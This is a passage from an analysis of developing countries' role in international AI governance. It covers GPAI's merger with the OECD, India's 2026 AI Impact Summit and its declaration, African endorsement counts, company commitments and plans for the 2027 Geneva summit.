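Abungu and colleagues, who were all affiliated with the ILINA Program, a research programme with Kenyan roots, wanted to show that developing countries could affect whether advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. They saw better pay for labellers as a side benefit. They considered an AI catastrophe plausible, but left to later research why a country like India should worry. One reason is that an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack would cross borders, and countries with weak hospitals and few security specialists would probably cope worst.

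The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review of the evidence, estimates that fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries. People who do not use AI are less exposed to a chatbot's bad advice, but a pathogen designed with AI could still harm them. The estimate also supports the critics, since most people in these regions are getting few of AI's benefits.

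Abungu and colleagues first argue that countries could gain influence by hosting the training of AI models. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there. Training can happen far from a model's users, so companies might do some of it in India, Singapore or Brazil. Host governments could then demand reports on large training runs, order pauses when a model showed dangerous behaviour, and send inspectors.

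This claim has become less plausible for most countries. The UN panel estimates that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Abungu and colleagues also used a threshold of 10 megawatts for a useful training site, but the largest sites now draw hundreds. Countries that attract one of these sites will gain some leverage, but few will.

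Later developments have weakened the claim about human feedback more than the others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. Abungu and colleagues reasoned that advanced AI would become more expensive to build if countries with many labellers raised wages or taxes. They admitted that leading companies might pay the higher costs, and that AI feedback might replace human feedback. Developers have since come to rely much more on AI feedback, and they also train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. The argument also had a problem from the start, because human feedback is one of the methods that make models safer. Taxing it might lead a company to do less safety work without making its model any less capable.

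Abungu and colleagues' argument about open models has held up much better. They argued that because anyone can download such a model and cheaply adapt it (fine-tuning), people in India or Singapore could turn a powerful open model into a dangerous one. In 2023 the evidence was modest. A small open model called Vicuna had scored 92% of ChatGPT's quality, with another AI model as the judge, but closer tests suggested that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style more than its ability. Open models have since come much closer to the best closed ones, as Kimi K3 shows. Abungu and colleagues also cited support for open release from Meta, IBM and others as evidence that the practice was far from over, and companies have kept releasing powerful open models. However, fine-tuning is now possible in so many places that rules in India alone would do little. The argument therefore supports including nearly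 every country more than it supports treating a few as especially important.

Abungu and colleagues also argued that developing countries can shape international rules by acting together. In 2001, African governments, notably South Africa's, and their allies secured a World Trade Organization declaration that made it easier for poor countries to override drug patents. In climate talks, India and others defended the principle that all countries share responsibility but rich ones must do more. But Abungu and colleagues warned that developing countries might use the same bargaining power to weaken safety rules if they came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their growth.

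Half of this warning has come true. The South Centre puts development first in its statement, and the two civil-society coalitions at the UN Dialogue asked for the climate principle to apply to AI. But the victories over drug patents and climate concerned binding agreements that needed developing countries' consent. Frontier AI has no comparable treaty, so nobody knows whether these countries could strengthen or weaken one.

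Another group of researchers rejects the choice between safety and development. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's summit. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, the AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab announced five projects for the first year:

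- tests of how well models work in different languages
- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, beginning with effects on labour markets
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

A model that misunderstands a woman in labour is both unsafe and useless for development, so research of this kind serves both safety and development. The network broadens the meaning of "AI safety", but none of the five projects deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the risks that concerned Abungu and colleagues. Several similar networks were starting at about the same time, and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras urged them to coordinate instead of competing.

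### Who speaks for the Global South

In the written consultation before the UN Dialogue, governments were the only group of respondents to rank capacity-building as their top priority. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Most groups outside government chose safety, which the critics say gets too much attention, but this does not necessarily mean they supported the Bletchley agenda. The form let respondents pick up to four of seven themes, and the one on safety had the broad title "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI". In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum explained its choice of this theme first, citing growing evidence of harm and the reliance on voluntary safety measures. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus" on AI safety at past summits and address harms that people in the Global South already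 suffer. The two coalitions used the word "safety" differently but had much the same worries.

The ranking also compares types of respondent, so it cannot show whether poor countries' governments differed from rich countries' governments, or whether Kenyan campaigners differed from British ones. It does suggest that a government's list is not a reliable guide to its country's priorities. Capacity-building brings governments money, infrastructure and investors, while safety rules can also restrain them. The African Union's own strategy includes unlawful surveillance among its risks. In Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, questioned the rush: "I don't see why the technology can't slow down."

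Civil-society groups raised the data labellers' case when governments did not, though these groups have no electoral mandate and disagree with one another. Abungu and colleagues foresaw that a government might stay quiet because it wanted to attract the AI industry, and that it could relax its labour laws to keep data labelling cheap.

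## India's attempt to open the forums, from GPAI to the AI Impact Summit

India has tried to change these forums from within. It helped found the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020, signed the Bletchley Declaration, joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and hosted the AI summit of February 2026. Few developing countries have as much influence, so if India could not change the forums, Senegal or Cambodia would have little reason to try. An Indian success would be harder to interpret, because smaller countries could not easily copy it.

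### GPAI's two New Delhi declarations

Fourteen countries and the EU launched GPAI to bring governments together with outside experts, who worked on practical AI projects. The founders included India and Mexico, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. No other founder was a developing country, unless Singapore counts as one, and Mexico already belonged to the OECD.

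India chaired GPAI in 2024, and its ministers met in New Delhi twice, in December 2023 and July 2024. Each meeting produced a declaration.

| Subject | December 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and data | Support for projects on equitable access | No specific mention |
| Agriculture | A new priority | No mention |
| Low- and middle-income countries | A focus in seeking new members | Same commitment repeated |
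| GPAI's independence | A commitment to strengthen it | A partnership with the OECD |
| Standing of members | No specific promise | Equal footing, inside or outside the OECD |
| Admission of new members | No procedure | Consensus of existing members |

The earlier text contains much of what developing countries had been asking for. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the members backed India's plan for projects to widen access to computing power, varied datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. They made sustainable agriculture a priority, including drought, soil quality and farm workers. They also supported developing skills and infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries. But the plan was to share resources through a partnership "among GPAI Members", Senegal was the only African member, and nobody promised any money.

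The ministers also committed themselves to GPAI's "independent and unique identity", but seven months later, in July 2024, they joined GPAI to the OECD's AI work. In the July text, they reaffirmed their commitment to a diverse membership but mentioned GPAI's independence only as something to which they had "stated" their dedication in 2023 (GPAI, 2024).

India gave up less than this suggests. The OECD had hosted GPAI from the start, and GPAI's terms of reference already referred to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which is the basis of the new partnership. In return, India gained equal standing with every OECD member without having to join the OECD. Members set work priorities by consensus, so India can block a programme it dislikes, which gives it a real say that it does not get from membership of the HAIP Friends Group.

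The merger mainly disadvantaged countries outside GPAI. It brought in all the OECD members that had not joined GPAI, and the OECD lists only six of the resulting 44 member countries as non-OECD members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Any of the 44 could now block an applicant.

When the OECD (2024) announced the merger, it said the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. Only two countries have joined since, Malta and Saudi Arabia, both in February 2026. Saudi Arabia counts as Global South on some definitions, but the World Bank classes both countries as high-income, so GPAI has gained no low- or middle-income members. Senegal is still its only African member.

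The conditions of entry may explain part of this. Applicants must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that they actively advance responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts, and pay €20,000 a year. The fee is small for a government, and if Saudi Arabia could meet the human rights condition, most African countries probably could too. Finding experts could be a bigger obstacle for a small ministry. Some governments may also see little reason to apply. Egypt already adheres to the Recommendation but is not a member of GPAI.

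Some of India's priorities survived the merger, at least as research subjects. Ministers and other delegates met again in New Delhi in February 2026, and the summary from GPAI (2026) lists AI's effect on agriculture among the partnership's key projects. GPAI also plans to collect live data on computing capacity, which could reveal how little some countries have but would not give them more. The members also want more organisations to take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework, so GPAI now helps to extend a G7 programme.

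### The AI Impact Summit

India had much more freedom as a summit host because it could set the agenda without any other member's consent. The AI Impact Summit was open to the public and was the first in the series held in a developing country. It drew about 600,000 people and delegations from more than 100 countries, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

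Seven working groups prepared the summit, on themes that the organisers called *chakras*:

- skills and jobs
- access to AI for excluded groups
- safe and trusted AI
- energy-efficient and resilient systems
- AI in science
- wider access to computing power and other AI resources
- economic growth and social good

Most of these subjects had been marginal at Bletchley. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" to share tools for testing AI systems, but the New Delhi declaration refers to a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose.

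The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact treats affordable internet connections and access to AI resources as conditions for benefiting from AI, but it is very weak. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the governments mostly "take note" of the summit's initiatives without promising to fund or join them. The text omits human rights, local languages and the workers who label training data, some of whom are Indian. It also offers less on catastrophic misuse than the Seoul ministerial statement, whose signatories agreed to work out thresholds for severe risks.

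### Counting the endorsements

Endorsement counts differ because governments kept signing after the summit. The National (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) explains that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next few days, bringing the total to 91. The latest list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

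Twelve of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text are African: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. That is twice the number in the UN count, which found only six African states party to any of seven earlier texts. Nigeria and South Africa were among those six but did not endorse the New Delhi text. Adding the Paris and New Delhi texts to the UN's sample would reduce the number of African states party to none of the texts from 48 to 39.

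The improvement looks smaller as a share of each summit's signatories.

| Text | Countries | African countries | African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 7 | 12% |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, 2026 | 90 | 12 | 13% |

Africa has 28% of the UN's member states. The lists have grown much longer since 2023, but the number of African countries on them has grown only slightly faster than the number of other countries.

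A longer list of endorsers also shows little about who took part. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, a Ugandan organisation that works on digital policy in Africa, reports that only two African heads of state attended, those of Mauritius and Seychelles, and that Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo sent ministers. By her count, seven of the twelve African endorsers sent neither a head of state nor a minister, while Togo sent a minister but did not endorse the declaration. Nalwoga also found few African voices in the high-level sessions, although African startups exhibited their work. Rwanda co-chaired the working group on skills, which is the best example of an African government having some say before the summit began.

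Nalwoga infers from the low number of endorsements that the organisers consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match African priorities. The first explanation is more plausible, since the agenda was closer to the African Union's AI strategy than any previous summit's. Another possibility is that some governments had no delegation in New Delhi and never considered the text. Nalwoga acknowledges that African governments have little money for attending such meetings.

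### Why the United States could sign

The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation and win broad support for them.

The American speech at the summit suggests a less flattering explanation, that India got broad agreement partly by asking for very little. Kratsios (2026), who runs the White House's science and technology office and led the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. The declaration was easy to reconcile with this position because in it the governments respected national sovereignty, recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and created no body with power over anyone.

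India and the United States also wanted to talk less about safety, for different reasons. Many developing countries thought safety was crowding out their own needs. Kratsios thought it slowed innovation and protected established companies. But he also counted equity among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that give bureaucrats an excuse for control. The two governments could therefore agree more easily on what to leave out of the text than on how to help poorer countries.

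Under Kratsios's offer, several American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for American AI systems, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers would help put them to use. This addresses the shortage of computing power and skills more concretely than the declaration does. But the help would come through bilateral deals whose terms the seller can largely set, and a country can accept such a deal without having a seat in any forum. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, warn that without some autonomy, countries in the Global Majority could end up renting large technology companies' models.

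### The Charter, the companies and the money

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI deals most directly with unequal access to computing power and other AI resources. It is a voluntary framework for widening that access and supporting local innovation. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, just over a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. Most governments noted the Charter's existence but did not endorse it.

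Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names four Indian participants: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The companies agreed to publish anonymised data about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve how they test their models in different languages and cultures, especially underrepresented ones.

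Fortune (2026) called these "safety commitments", although neither concerns the severe risks that companies had promised to manage in Seoul. The commitment on languages does address a specific African and Indian complaint. Better testing could reveal a model's mistakes in a language such as Wolof, but the company would still have to correct them, and the commitments are voluntary.

Singh and colleagues put the investment announced at the summit at more than $200 billion. Nearly all of it comes from two Indian conglomerates. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Google also announced a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. These plans would increase India's computing power, but they do nothing directly for Mozambique or Bolivia. Even within India the benefits are uneven, because most data centres are in cities that are already short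 of water. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that Indian data centres' water use will more than double between 2025 and 2030, to 358 billion litres a year.

India's interests therefore differ from those of the developing countries it hoped to speak for. India can attract data centres and has companies that build large models. Most of the others need help with access, and the Charter, which offered that help, drew much less support.

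### Who had influence in New Delhi

Civil-society groups found the summit more open than its predecessors but had little influence over it. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, welcome the less Western agenda but say companies captured the event. They cite Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House office that Kratsios now runs. She praised the decision to open the summit beyond invited guests, but said civil-society organisations were shut out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. The dates also overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

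Alanoca and Okolo worry particularly about who defines terms such as "sovereignty". Companies can sell a government a closed AI system and call the result "sovereignty", even if the government cannot inspect it. The main sessions included few critics, so such claims went largely unchallenged.

Hickok and colleagues, who work at the Global Network Initiative and at National Law University Delhi, describe much the same pattern. They credit India with including civil-society sessions in the official programme, and their own side event brought together more than 400 experts. But they found no way for these discussions to feed into the decisions. They object that the organisers chose to let civil society in and could limit its role, just as Britain had decided which governments came to Bletchley.

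The declaration's critics disagree about how much it should have achieved. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* calls its governance commitments "operationally thin". The South African institute notes that earlier summits led to a network of safety institutes and a coalition on AI's environmental effects, while New Delhi produced no new coalition of middle powers. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab regrets the absence of enforceable standards but accepts that no previous summit had been designed to produce them. Research ICT Africa's criticism is harder to answer, because Seoul and Paris started lasting cooperation without binding commitments.

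DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, also noticed that the declaration does not mention the UN's scientific panel or its Global Dialogue, which was then five months away. The omission is odd for a summit meant to widen participation, since every country has a seat in the Dialogue. Kratsios had complained in New Delhi about the Dialogue's "general atmosphere of fear", so mentioning it might have led the US to withhold its endorsement, though there is no direct evidence that India left it out for this reason.

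The summit's supporters give more weight to its change of subject. The South Centre saw it as focusing on developing countries' needs, and DFRLab also thinks India moved the conversation away from a few elite capitals. Singh and colleagues expect later hosts to find the new direction hard to reverse. India did change what the summit was about, but the series still has no secretariat, no agreed way to choose hosts and no obligation on the next host to keep any of India's themes.

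### The pledges and the next two summits

Nobody formally tracks whether governments and companies keep their summit promises. In April 2026, Hickok and colleagues found that many of the New Delhi initiatives were still at an early stage. The *Key Outcomes* page from the Indian government's IndiaAI mostly lists frameworks, principles and guidance notes, which are a starting point for cooperation but do not train anyone or supply computing power. GPAI's members have said they will contribute to the Trusted AI Commons. India aims to have 100,000 AI chips in its national computing programme by the end of 2026.

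The Global AI Impact Commons is more developed. It describes AI projects that have already produced benefits, and the money, staff and technology each one needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for Indian courts that is now being tested in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition. Singh and colleagues think the collection could become irrelevant without permanent funding and regular updates, and suggest adding projects that failed. Their judgement deserves attention because they work at Carnegie India, which helped build the collection.

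Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the summit's stated aims again include the word "safe". Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can all take part in events beforehand.

Some signs suggest that India's concerns will remain on the agenda. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants to emphasise developing countries' participation in AI. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers do not control AI governance. In October 2026 Parmelin called India a key partner for Geneva and backed equitable access to AI's benefits, according to the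 Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

Attendance could still suffer. Alanoca and Okolo point out that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and that many participants from poorer countries will need visas as well as money. Switzerland expects the summit to cost about six million francs, and La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that sponsors are to have no influence over it. Limiting sponsors' influence addresses one of the complaints about New Delhi, but it doesn't cover travel for campaigners from poorer countries.

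The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). The 2028 summit will count as a return to the Global South only if that term includes the UAE, one of the richest countries in the world.
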